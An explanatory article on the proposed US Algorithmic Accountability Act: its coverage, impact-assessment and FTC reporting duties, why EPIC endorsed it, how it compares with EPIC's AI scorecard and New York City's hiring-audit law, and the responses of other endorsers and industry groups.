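# EPIC's endorsement of the Algorithmic Accountability Act

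## What the bill would require of companies

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a proposed United States federal law that would require large companies to study the software they use to decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical care. Companies would have to report some of their findings to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection and competition agency. The bill's chief sponsors, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, introduced it in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, but no version has left committee.

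The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a Washington nonprofit, founded in 1994, that works on privacy through advocacy, research and litigation. It announced its support for the bill's 2022 version in *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) and also endorsed the 2023 and 2025 versions. EPIC (2025) says it has backed the bill since 2019. The 2022 text is the best one to read first because later versions kept its structure.

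### Which companies the bill covers

Coverage depends on three nested definitions. An *automated decision system* is any system, software or process that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment." A spreadsheet that adds up points would qualify, even without machine learning. The definition excludes only passive infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage.

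A *critical decision* is one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services, or on the cost, terms or availability of these. The FTC could add comparable services by rule. An *augmented critical decision process* is any procedure that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision. The system's output need only be a basis for the decision, so the definition includes a procedure in which a clerk reads a score and then approves or refuses an applicant.

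A company that runs one of these processes is a *covered entity* if it meets any of three tests:

- more than $50 million in average annual gross receipts over the previous three tax years
- more than $250 million in equity value over the same period
- use of identifying information about more than 1 million consumers, households or devices to develop or deploy such systems

A company is also covered if a business that meets one of these tests substantially owns or controls it. Suppliers face lower thresholds of $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value, but only if they built the system they offer for the critical decision process of a company above the higher thresholds, or reasonably expect such a company to use it in one. The bill defines "deploy" to include offering something for sale or license, so it can cover vendors that don't make the decisions themselves. Companies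 stay covered for three years after they last met the criteria, and the dollar amounts rise with consumer prices.

The bill would apply only to businesses under the FTC's jurisdiction in section 5(a)(2) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which exempts banks, federal credit unions and common carriers, among others. This limit is not apparent from the list of critical decisions. For example, the bill would cover a mortgage broker's loan-scoring model but not a bank's.

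### What a covered company must do

The bill directs the FTC to write regulations and specifies much of what they must contain. The central duty is the *impact assessment*, an ongoing study of how a system or decision process performs and how it affects consumers. For a critical decision process, the study must start before deployment and continue afterwards. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), which repeats the 2022 duties with small drafting corrections, lists thirteen elements of the assessment.

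The company first records the known harms and failures of any process the new one replaces, as a baseline. It documents where its data came from, who labeled it and how, whether people consented to its use, and how well it represents the population the system will be used to evaluate. It defines successful performance, measures the system in testing and in real use, and compares the two. It examines privacy risks and security measures. It also assesses how far consumers get notice, an explanation, and a way to opt out, correct an error or appeal. The explanation includes which factors would have changed the decision if they had been different.

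A company must evaluate whether the system performs differently by race, color, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status or veteran status, including combinations of these. This check for *differential performance* is the part of the assessment closest to discrimination law, but it covers only traits "for which the covered entity has information." A business that never asks applicants their race may use a proxy such as ZIP codes, and must then document its method. It may also report that it could not run the comparison because the data was too sensitive to collect. This is a reasonable concession to privacy, but it could let some companies skip the most important bias test.

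Companies must consult people inside the firm, such as employees and ethics teams, and independent outsiders, such as advocates for affected groups and technical experts. They have to record which recommendations they used, which they did not, and why. They must also train the relevant staff and consider whether to prohibit certain uses of the system.

If an assessment identifies a likely material harm with legal or similarly significant effects, the company must "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" it in a timely manner. The bill mentions withdrawing the system from the market as one possible step, but no test result triggers a ban. A company that leaves a harm in place must record its justification, including the compelling, non-discriminatory interest involved and why nothing else would serve that interest.

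Companies would have to complete the assessment elements, the consultation and the contents of their reports only "to the extent possible." The Office of Senator Baldwin's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section*, a plain-language guide to the bill, explains that impact assessment is a young practice with no settled norms for what is good enough. The bill would therefore require companies to give the FTC a list of every requirement they attempted but found infeasible, with reasons. The consequences of giving a weak reason would depend on the FTC's rules and how willing it is to enforce them.

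### What the FTC sees and what the public sees

Each covered company would send the FTC a *summary report* before it deploys any new system or process, and another every year while the system or process stays in use. This is a filing and not an application: the bill contains no step at which the FTC approves a system. The full assessment stays with the company, which must keep its records for three years after it stops using the system. (The Office of Senator Baldwin guide gives five years, but the bill text has three.)

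The FTC would use the summary reports to build a searchable public repository, which would contain less information than the reports themselves. It would update the repository quarterly and let anyone download it. It would also publish an annual report of trends, aggregate statistics and anonymized lessons.

| Information | Full assessment (company only) | Summary report (FTC) | Public repository |
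|---|---|---|---|
| The decision that the company automates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where the data came from | Yes | Yes | Where possible |
| How the company measures performance | Yes | Yes | Type of metric, where possible |
| Test results, including gaps between groups | Yes | Yes | Not on the list |
| Likely harms and steps to reduce them | Yes | Yes | Not on the list |
| Reasons for leaving a harm in place | Yes | Optional | Not on the list |
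| Consumers' complaints and appeals | Yes | Optional | Not on the list |
| How to contest a decision or opt out | Yes | Yes | Link, if there is one |

The repository would hold only a "limited subset" of each summary report. A visitor would learn what kind of accuracy measure a company uses, but not necessarily the score. The FTC must weigh consumers' need for information against commercial risk to the companies when designing the repository. Legisletter's *H.R. 5511* (2026), a bill-tracking site's summary of the 2025 House version, overstates what would be published when it describes the repository as a public database of AI audit reports.

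The FTC may add items to the summary report that it finds essential for consumer protection, and it would share the reports privately with federal standards bodies and with agencies that regulate the decisions in question. Under the nondisclosure clause, the bill itself does not require companies to hand over the rest of an assessment. But the bill also preserves the FTC's authority under other laws, so investigators could presumably still demand the full document in a case.

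### A landlord and its software vendor

Suppose a landlord with $60 million in average annual receipts buys tenant-screening software from a vendor with $8 million. The software scores applicants on their credit history and eviction record, and leasing staff refuse anyone below a cutoff. The Office of Senator Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, a summary of that year's bill, cites a lawsuit alleging that a similar system disproportionately rejected Black and Hispanic renters because it relied on credit history and ignored their federal housing vouchers.

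The landlord is a covered entity because the bill lists housing as a critical decision, the score is a basis for the refusal, and the landlord's $60 million in receipts exceeds the $50 million threshold. The vendor is also covered because its receipts exceed $5 million and it sells the software expecting landlords of that size to use it on applicants. If the landlord took in only $30 million and also fell below the equity and data thresholds, it would not be covered, and neither would the vendor unless another client was large enough. The bill requires the larger company to tell its vendors that it is a covered entity so that they know whether they might be covered too.

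The vendor would assess its software and file a summary report before putting it on the market and each year afterward. The landlord would assess the whole screening process, including the cutoff and what staff do with the scores, and file its own initial and annual reports. Read literally, the bill would also require the landlord to assess the software itself, since using a system counts as deploying it.

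The landlord may not know how the vendor built the score, and the vendor may not know where the landlord set the cutoff. Under the bill, either company could give this missing information as a reason for an incomplete assessment. The FTC would have to consider, when writing the rules, that companies may need information from developers, but the bill itself does not require vendors to supply it. Unless the rules fix this, two reports on the same screening process could each leave out what the other company knows.

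Suppose testing shows that applicants with housing vouchers fail far more often than others with the same ability to pay. The landlord would have to attempt a remedy, perhaps by counting the voucher as income or giving less weight to credit history. The FTC would see the disparity in the summary report. If the landlord changed nothing, it would record its reasons in the full assessment but could leave them out of the summary report.

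A rejected tenant could search the repository for the landlord's name. The entry would show that the company uses an automated process to decide on rental applications, any uses of the software that the company publicly prohibits and, where possible, the sources of the data and the type of performance metric. It would also link to instructions for contesting a decision, if the landlord has any. It would not include the tenant's score, the reason for the refusal, or rejection rates by race. The bill also would not entitle the tenant to an appeal. Legisletter points out that companies would have to assess whether they offer opt-outs and appeals, but would not have to offer them.

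### Enforcement and timetable

The bill would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, with the penalties set by the Federal Trade Commission Act. State attorneys general and other state-authorized officials could sue on behalf of residents after notifying the FTC, which could join the case. It would also be unlawful to knowingly give a company substantial help in breaking the rules, and no private contract could waive the duties. The bill contains no private right of action, so the rejected tenant could not use it to sue the landlord. It would not preempt stricter state and local laws.

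To do this work, the FTC would get a Bureau of Technology, led by a Chief Technologist, with at least 50 staff within two years of enactment. The FTC could also appoint 25 more people to its consumer enforcement division. Senator Wyden's office describes the two together as resources to hire 75 staff, but the bill requires only the 50 in the bureau. Congress would still have to appropriate the money for both, because the bill only authorizes it.

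The timetable is slow. The FTC would have up to two years after enactment to issue the regulations, and they would take effect two years after that. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027 and the FTC used all its time, the sequence would be as follows:

- By January 1, 2029, the FTC issues the regulations.
- On January 1, 2031, the regulations take effect and companies' duties begin.
- By June 30, 2031, the repository opens to the public.
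- By January 1, 2032, the FTC publishes its first annual report.

The FTC would then have to review the regulations at least once every five years. The long lead time gives companies a chance to build testing programs, but it also means the first summary reports could describe systems quite different from those in use when Congress voted.

### How the text has changed

The 2019 bill's general aim was to "study and fix flawed computer algorithms." The sponsors kept that aim in 2022 and clarified which algorithms and companies the bill covers, according to *The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the Future of Algorithmic Regulation* (2022). They also promoted disclosure, and the headline of *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), from the Office of Congresswoman Clarke, included "New Public Disclosures."

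The sponsors changed their presentation of the bill much more than its text between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 summary from Senator Wyden's office opens with artificial intelligence, from generative systems to simple rules-based automation, and contrasts the bill with proposals for new agencies or licensing regimes. The bill's definition of an automated decision system was already broad enough to cover generative AI, so it needed no amendment.

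In 2025 the two chambers' versions began to use different terms. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) keeps the earlier terms and duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) has a different official title, which calls for impact assessments of "certain algorithms." It uses a single term, *covered algorithm*, in place of the Senate's automated decision systems and augmented critical decision processes. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarizes legislation, the term means a computational process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques, and that affects actions such as making decisions, helping people make them, ranking information or creating products.

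The Office of Congresswoman Clarke (2025) calls the Senate bill a companion to the House bill, and most of their provisions match: the size thresholds, the initial and annual reports, the repository, the staffing, and the enforcement by the FTC and the states. But their definitions differ, which could lead to different results. If the vendor's screening software were a fixed scorecard that subtracted points for each past eviction, the Senate bill would plainly cover it, because any computation is enough under its definition. Under the House bill, the vendor could argue that simple arithmetic is not a technique similar to machine learning.

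The House definition is broader in one respect, since it mentions ranking and product creation and the Senate's does not. That may add little in practice, because the House bill keeps the definition of a critical decision and its summary reports must still describe a critical decision. The House and Senate would have to pass the same text before either version could become law, so they would have to settle whether a plain scorecard meets the definition.

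## Why EPIC backed the bill, and how it compares with EPIC's own standards

EPIC launched an international campaign on algorithmic transparency in 2015, before the bill existed. In 2018 it proposed basing federal legislation on the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles meant to maximize AI's benefits, minimize its risks and protect human rights. That November it urged senators to write them into US law. By April 2019 more than 250 experts and 60 organizations had endorsed the guidelines.

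The sponsors introduced the first version of the bill that month, and EPIC responded favorably but did not endorse it. In *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019), EPIC said that it supported algorithmic transparency and had already asked Congress to require "Algorithmic Fairness Assessments" before anyone adopts automated decision tools. EPIC later claimed to have supported the bill since 2019. That fairly describes its sympathies, but its posts on the bill did not explicitly endorse it until February 2022.

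EPIC said then that the bill would create a "critical baseline of understanding" about the use of algorithms at sensitive points in people's lives. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said that algorithms often reinforce bias, that few people can see how they work, and that companies rarely answer for discriminatory results. A longer version of her statement, in *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (Office of U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, 2022), adds that people applying for jobs, housing, loans and college are "screened and scored by opaque algorithms," often without knowing it.

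EPIC's 2023 endorsement contains no new reasoning. The Office of U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) reprints Fitzgerald's words from the year before, which still refer to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. In September 2025, EPIC endorsed the bill again and mentioned its support for similar safeguards in many states. That February, for example, EPIC (2025) wrote to a Maryland House committee to support a state bill on AI and consumer protection.

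### Why EPIC puts disclosure first

The endorsements are only a few sentences each, but together they amount to an argument:

1. Companies use scoring systems to make important decisions about people.
2. These systems can reproduce existing discrimination.
3. People outside the company usually can't see how the systems work, or even that they exist.
4. So the law should start by making companies study their systems and disclose what they find.

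Good evidence supports the premises. Tobin-Miyaji's *Assessing the Assessments*, EPIC's June 2025 report on risk assessments, cites a survey of more than 400 California landlords. Almost two-thirds received tenant-screening reports with an algorithmic score or recommendation, and they often relied heavily on the score without examining the report behind it. Renters generally don't know which company is assessing them or how it calculates the score. As evidence of discrimination, EPIC's report cites a 2020 study that found that an algorithm hospitals used to prioritize patients for kidney transplants unfairly kept Black patients from receiving them.

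The third premise explains why EPIC would start with disclosure even though discrimination in hiring, housing and lending is already illegal. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that a score exists has little chance of challenging it. Tobin-Miyaji argues that enforcing any civil or consumer right is nearly impossible without meaningful transparency.

This is also the most natural reading of "baseline of understanding." The bill would establish which companies automate which decisions, what data they use and how they test the results. Regulators and legislators could then decide what else to require. A company's report would contribute to this baseline even if it showed that the company's system works badly.

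EPIC also expects assessments to change what companies do. According to Tobin-Miyaji, a company that must look for harms before it deploys a system has a reason to fix them before anyone gets hurt. Tobin-Miyaji compares the requirement to drug approval, in which a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. That comparison supports a stronger law than this bill, because the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug, while the bill would give the FTC no such power over a scoring system.

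### EPIC's doubts about paperwork

EPIC has long known that companies can complete assessments without changing anything. In June 2022, four months after the first endorsement, Fitzgerald called for stronger requirements so that assessments of algorithms "do not simply become box-checking exercises." Fitzgerald wanted companies to explain how they developed each algorithm, what data they trained it on, and what it was for. EPIC's *Bloomberg Government* (2022), which reports the box-checking remark, doesn't name which bill Fitzgerald was discussing.

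EPIC explained its reasoning most fully a year later to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), EPIC drew on the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman's account of *symbolic compliance*. Waldman argues that when a privacy law is vague and mostly prescribes procedures, companies interpret it in their own favor and produce risk assessments and policies that protect them from liability but do little for consumers.

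EPIC's remedy was an auditing standard based on the substance of anti-discrimination law, with independent investigations and reports. It also wanted audits to look for *disparate impact*, meaning worse results for a protected group whether or not anyone intended them. EPIC worried that the word "bias" might suggest intent, and that an audit for bias alone could therefore miss violations of civil rights law.

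The Algorithmic Accountability Act consists mostly of procedures, so this criticism could apply to it. Yet EPIC treats the bill favorably in the same comments. It compared the 2022 version with four other assessment frameworks and credited the bill with fourteen of fifteen features, while Colorado's privacy law had nine. The missing feature was publication of the assessment, because the public would see only part of each summary report.

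EPIC was generous in counting third-party testing among the fourteen items it marked "included." The Senate text mentions independent auditing only as one possible way to consult stakeholders, so a company could satisfy this clause by asking advocates for feedback, without hiring an auditor.

### The bill against EPIC's scorecard

In June 2024 EPIC published a checklist for judging AI bills. Williams, in *AI Legislation Scorecard*, describes the checklist's criteria as minimum standards for the responsible use of commercial AI. The checklist doesn't rate any particular bill. The table below applies its main criteria to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but the verdicts are not EPIC's.

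| What the scorecard asks for | What the bill does |
|---|---|
| Define systems by their function, and include simple ones | Yes in the Senate version, less clearly in the House version |
| Cover systems that influence a decision without controlling it | Yes |
| Assess systems before deployment and regularly afterward | Yes |
| Send assessments to the regulator without waiting for a request | Summary reports only |
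| Publish results in a central repository | Creates a repository, but need not publish test results |
| Let the regulator write rules | Yes |
| Leave more protective state and local laws in place | Yes |
| Ban algorithmic discrimination | No |
| Require independent audits | No |
| Pause a system that shows signs of bias | No, the company must attempt a remedy |
| Let people opt out and have a human decide | No, the company only assesses whether it offers this |
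| Limit personal data to what is necessary (*data minimization*) | No |
| Let individuals sue (*private right of action*) | No |

The bill does well on definitions and reporting but badly on nearly everything that would forbid a practice or give an individual a right. It also includes none of the scorecard's outright bans on some uses of AI, such as social scoring, emotion recognition and facial recognition that searches for one face among many.

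Suppose again that testing of the landlord's tenant-screening software shows that applicants with housing vouchers fail unusually often. Under EPIC's standards, this would count as a sign of discrimination because the list of protected traits includes source of income. The landlord would have to stop using the software until the problem was fixed, and abandon it if it couldn't be fixed. Applicants would have learned about the software early enough to ask for a human decision, and could sue both the landlord and the vendor. Under the bill, the landlord would have to attempt a remedy but could keep scoring applicants in the meantime.

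The scorecard came out after EPIC's 2022 and 2023 endorsements but more than a year before the 2025 one. EPIC's 2025 announcement mentions none of the gaps. The endorsement doesn't necessarily contradict the scorecard, since Williams designed it for comprehensive AI bills and notes that some provisions won't be relevant to narrower ones. A bill about impact assessments could be worth passing even if it leaves bans and individual rights to other laws. Tobin-Miyaji similarly calls risk assessments "a first and relatively noncontroversial step" and wants Congress to combine them with data minimization and civil rights protections.

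But this defense only works if the first step is useful without the others.

### Can companies assess themselves?

Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, call the bill pragmatic and prefer some of its features to those of the European proposal at the time. They like its focus on decisions, which avoids arguments about what counts as AI, and its requirement to compare a new system with the process it replaces, since human judges are biased too.

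Mökander and colleagues' most serious criticism concerns the bill's test for differences between groups. The bill tells companies to check for "differential performance" but lets them choose what performance means. They give the example of a lender that approves the same share of applicants from every group but offers some groups smaller loans. If the lender measures only approval rates, it will find no difference. A company could also stop collecting data on protected traits to avoid the comparison. Even a well-defined test can fail, since researchers have built discriminatory algorithms that pass standard fairness audits.

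Better drafting can't solve all of this. A system can be fair in one sense and unfair in another, and Mökander and colleagues point out that several popular definitions of fairness are incompatible in all but trivial cases. Under the bill, the company would often have to choose between them, unless the FTC's rules made the choice.

They also worry that large companies could avoid the bill by contracting out decisions to small ones. This loophole looks narrower than they suggest, because a large landlord that buys scores from a tiny vendor would still have to assess its own screening process. The harder case is a small contractor that makes the whole decision for the landlord.

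Tobin-Miyaji objects to all size thresholds because revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a company can do. The report's example is Clearview AI, which has about 35 employees and sells facial recognition built on photos taken from the internet without people's consent. The bill partly meets this objection with its alternative threshold of 1 million consumers, households or devices. But that threshold helps only if the company also uses a system for a critical decision, and the bill's list of such decisions does not clearly include a police search for a suspect.

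Tobin-Miyaji's *Assessing the Assessments* is less strict about independence than the scorecard, which requires independent auditors in every case. It would let companies conduct most risk assessments themselves and require an outside assessor only for especially large or risky uses that affect civil rights. Many of the bill's critical decisions would probably require an outside assessor under this standard. The report would also require developers to give their customers all the information needed for an assessment, which the bill does not.

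HireVue, a company that sells automated job interviews, shows what can go wrong when a company controls its own audit. In 2021 it announced that an independent auditor had found that its software "does not harbor bias." According to Tobin-Miyaji, the audit covered a narrow use and not the more controversial ones, such as facial analysis, and HireVue restricted what others could do with the published report. Hiring an independent auditor was not enough, because someone other than HireVue also needed to decide what the auditor would examine and who could read the results.

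However, EPIC does not want companies to publish their full assessments. Tobin-Miyaji accepts that a company may hide embarrassing risks if it knows the public will read every word. As a compromise, the report proposes giving the regulator the full assessment and the public a detailed summary. Under the bill, the FTC gets only a summary, and the public gets only an extract from it.

### Evidence from New York City

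New York City has tried a disclosure law on a smaller scale. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. Like the federal bill, the law doesn't require a company to stop using a tool that gets a bad result.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find these disclosures. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so rates could differ for other kinds of work.

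The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would have to audit it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where a missing audit could mean that the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided its tool is exempt.

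The audits that employers did publish looked reassuring at first. They report an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8.

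Selective publication may explain part of this. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits published through early November 2024. It found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because an audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count.

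The calculations also left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown, which affected 83% of the audits. Suppose the example above had 20 more applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would fall to 40 / 120, or 33%, and the impact ratio to 0.67. If all were women whom the tool selected, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This assumption is extreme, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing people resembled the other applicants, the figure dropped to 28%.

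Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets employers pool data from several users of the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains data on few or none of its own applicants. It also permits test data when there isn't enough real data, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores.

The federal bill would avoid some of these problems. It would give researchers a central repository to search, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend and New York lacks. It would also cover any tool whose output is a basis for the decision, so fewer employers could claim an exemption. Even so, a company missing from the repository might have no covered system, or might have failed to report one.

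The bill is weaker than the city's law in two respects, since it requires neither an independent auditor nor publication of the results. It also has the same problem of missing data as the law, because companies don't have to know their applicants' race.

New York's other lesson is about enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the changes the Comptroller recommended.

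The FTC would have more technical staff and could investigate without waiting for a complaint, but it would also have to check reports from companies across the country.

None of this research shows whether hiring in New York became fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The city got many of its disclosures from employers that chose to make them, and it has no comparable data on other employers. A federal law with compulsory reports to the FTC could produce better evidence, but only if the FTC required companies to measure the same things and checked their answers.

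## Who else supported the bill, and how industry responded

EPIC was one of many groups that endorsed the bill but wanted more than it offers. The sponsors have published a list of endorsers for each version since 2022. The Office of U.S. Senator Ron Wyden named 19 supporters in February 2022 and 16 in September 2023. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025) named six for the latest House bill. Most endorsers are advocacy groups, but the lists also include individual experts, a professional association and two small companies.

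| Lists | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| 2022, 2023 and 2025 | EPIC, Color of Change |
| 2022 and 2023 | Access Now, Accountable Tech, Aerica Shimizu Banks, Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, Fight for the Future, Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), Montreal AI Ethics Institute, National Hispanic Media Coalition, Open Technology Institute, Parity AI (later Vera), US PIRG |
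| 2022 and 2025 | AI For the People |
| 2022 only | Credo AI, JustFix, Brandie Nonnecke, OpenMined |
| 2023 only | Anti-Defamation League, Encode Justice |
| 2025 only | Consumer Federation of America, Demand Progress, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law |

A group missing from a list has not necessarily withdrawn its support. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2022) announced that year's bill four days after Wyden's office published its list of 19 supporters, but left out the Open Technology Institute, the National Hispanic Media Coalition and AI For the People. All three endorsed a later version. The 2025 names come from a press release rather than a separate list of supporters, which may partly explain why there are so few.

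The lists also show little about how closely each group studied each version. The 2023 statements from EPIC and Consumer Reports were both reprints, though Senator Ron Wyden's office attributed the Consumer Reports statement to a different staff member than it had the year before.

### What the endorsers wanted

Color of Change, a racial justice organization, supported the bill as a civil rights measure. Its vice president, Arisha Hatch, said in 2022 that unchecked bias in algorithms exposes Black people to discrimination in health care, housing, education and employment. Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for consumers, was also concerned that poorly designed algorithms can be inaccurate or inconsistent for everyone. It valued the bill as a way for researchers and policymakers to find out whom these systems affect, which is close to EPIC's reason for endorsing it.

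Access Now, an international digital rights group, supported the bill on human rights grounds and complained that companies using these systems "usually answer to no one." IEEE, the engineers' professional association, acknowledged the benefits of automation but saw too few safeguards against the misuse of data. Its letter refers to the Algorithmic Accountability Act "of 2021," so IEEE apparently commented on a draft before the sponsors introduced the bill.

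The most concrete statement came from Georges Clement, executive director of the tenants' organization JustFix. He said that three or four companies control the algorithms that screen renters, and that these algorithms often rely on credit information that has no bearing on whether someone can pay the rent. He added that they also mix up tenants with common names, who get no chance to dispute the error.

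Clement expected the bill to make the algorithms' data, testing and adverse impacts more transparent, but most of that information would go to the FTC rather than to renters. The bill also would not give renters a right to correct the record if the software confused them with someone else.

Some other endorsers expected more from the bill than its text provides. Access Now's *Algorithmic decision-making in the U.S. needs accountability* (2022) describes the repository as a place for consumers to contest decisions, but the repository would only link to a company's own instructions for doing so, if the company had any. The Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, backed the 2023 version partly because social media platforms had used AI in ways that spread hate. The bill would do little about that problem because its list of critical decisions doesn't include choosing which posts people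 see.

Many supporters acknowledged that the bill was only a beginning. Hatch called companies' audits of themselves "a first step" and said that "prevention will be key." Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the practices of large technology companies, called the 2023 bill "a critical first step." Senator Jeff Merkley, a cosponsor, said "This bill is step one" in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

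The endorsers did not all describe the same next step. Access Now said in 2023 that governments should ban systems that are incompatible with human rights, which this bill does not do. EPIC wants independent audits and a right to sue. All these groups could endorse a bill limited to assessment and disclosure, whatever they wanted afterward, so the number of endorsers is a poor guide to how many would consider the bill sufficient.

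### Endorsers that sell compliance services

Two of the 2022 endorsers stood to make money from the bill. Parity AI described itself as "an algorithm auditing platform," and Credo AI sells software and services for managing AI risks. The bill doesn't require companies to hire an outside auditor, but a large company that had to assess its systems every year would be a likely customer for both.

Parity's chief executive, Liz O'Sullivan, said that the company had seen "the troubling underside" of many algorithms. Her testimony is useful because auditors see systems that the public can't, though she has a stake in the bill. O'Sullivan endorsed the bill again in 2023, after the company had become Vera, this time citing generative AI as a reason for urgency.

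Tech Brew's *The Algorithmic Accountability Act is back* (2022) reported that the new version had more industry support than the 2019 one, but didn't name any supporters. Parity and Credo are the only companies that the sponsors listed in their own right. None of the lists includes a major AI developer, or a large employer, lender or landlord that would have to file reports.

### The software industry's qualified agreement

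BSA, also called the Software Alliance or Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. Its members in 2023 included Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday. On the day the sponsors introduced the 2022 bill, BSA (2022) agreed with the bill's "core proposition" that organizations developing or using high-risk AI should have to perform impact assessments. BSA had published its own method for these assessments the year before.

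But BSA didn't endorse the bill. It wanted the text to target high-risk systems more clearly and to divide the duties sensibly between developers, which build a system, and deployers, which use it. By September 2023 it seemed less worried about targeting. BSA (2023) said the new version "rightly focuses on high-risk uses" and called mandatory assessments "the right overall approach," but doubted the bill would be workable. The duties had barely changed since 2022, so BSA may have read the same language more favorably.

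At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing nine days earlier, published as *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, had described the law BSA wanted. She said that voluntary guides, including BSA's own, "are not enough," and that Congress should require companies to run risk management programs, assess high-risk uses every year, and publicly certify that they had done both.

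This is close to the bill on assessment but weaker on disclosure. A public certificate would show that the landlord in the earlier example had assessed its tenant-screening process, but not that applicants with housing vouchers failed unusually often. The bill would require the landlord to report that result to the FTC.

BSA has a good point about the division of duties. Espinel told the senators that developers and users know different things about a system and can reduce its risks in different ways. Yet the bill doesn't require the screening vendor to share what it knows with the landlord.

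In written answers after the hearing, Espinel pointed to the European Union's draft AI Act, which would make developers of high-risk systems tell deployers about the systems' capabilities and limitations. A similar clause would fix part of the problem in the American bill. EPIC has recommended a similar duty, so it should welcome the clause too.

The law would still need careful drafting. If it made the vendor responsible only for the software and the landlord only for its use, each could blame the other for a discriminatory result. It would need to make both responsible for how the score and the cutoff work together.

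### Testing the Chamber of Commerce's objections

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), the country's largest business lobby, opposed the House version of the bill, H.R. 6580, in a letter to a House subcommittee on March 1, 2022. Its two main objections were that the bill would impose assessments on "all automated decision systems, rather than just high-risk applications," and that many companies would be "stuck waiting for Federal Trade Commission approval" of low-risk systems.

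LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), a legislative tracking page, lists the House bill as the same as the Senate's, so the Senate text can be used to check both claims.

A company would have to file a summary report before deploying its system, but it could launch without waiting for a reply, so the claim about approval is wrong.

A narrower complaint about delay would have been reasonable. Before launch, a company would need to test the system, consult employees and outsiders, and write the report. A cautious company might also hold the product back until its lawyers were satisfied with the paperwork. These delays would depend mostly on the company's own work rather than on waiting for the FTC.

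Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, raised a related concern in a written question to Espinel. He said impact assessments reminded him of the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before making major decisions. The comparison is a useful warning that assessments can become a burden, but it fits this bill poorly because a company assessing its own software would decide for itself whether to proceed, without needing the federal approval that a pipeline does.

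The Chamber's claim about "all automated decision systems" is also wrong, but this mistake is easier to understand because the bill defines the term very broadly. The duties apply only where such a system plays a part in a critical decision, so the landlord would have to assess its tenant-screening software but not a program that schedules boiler repairs.

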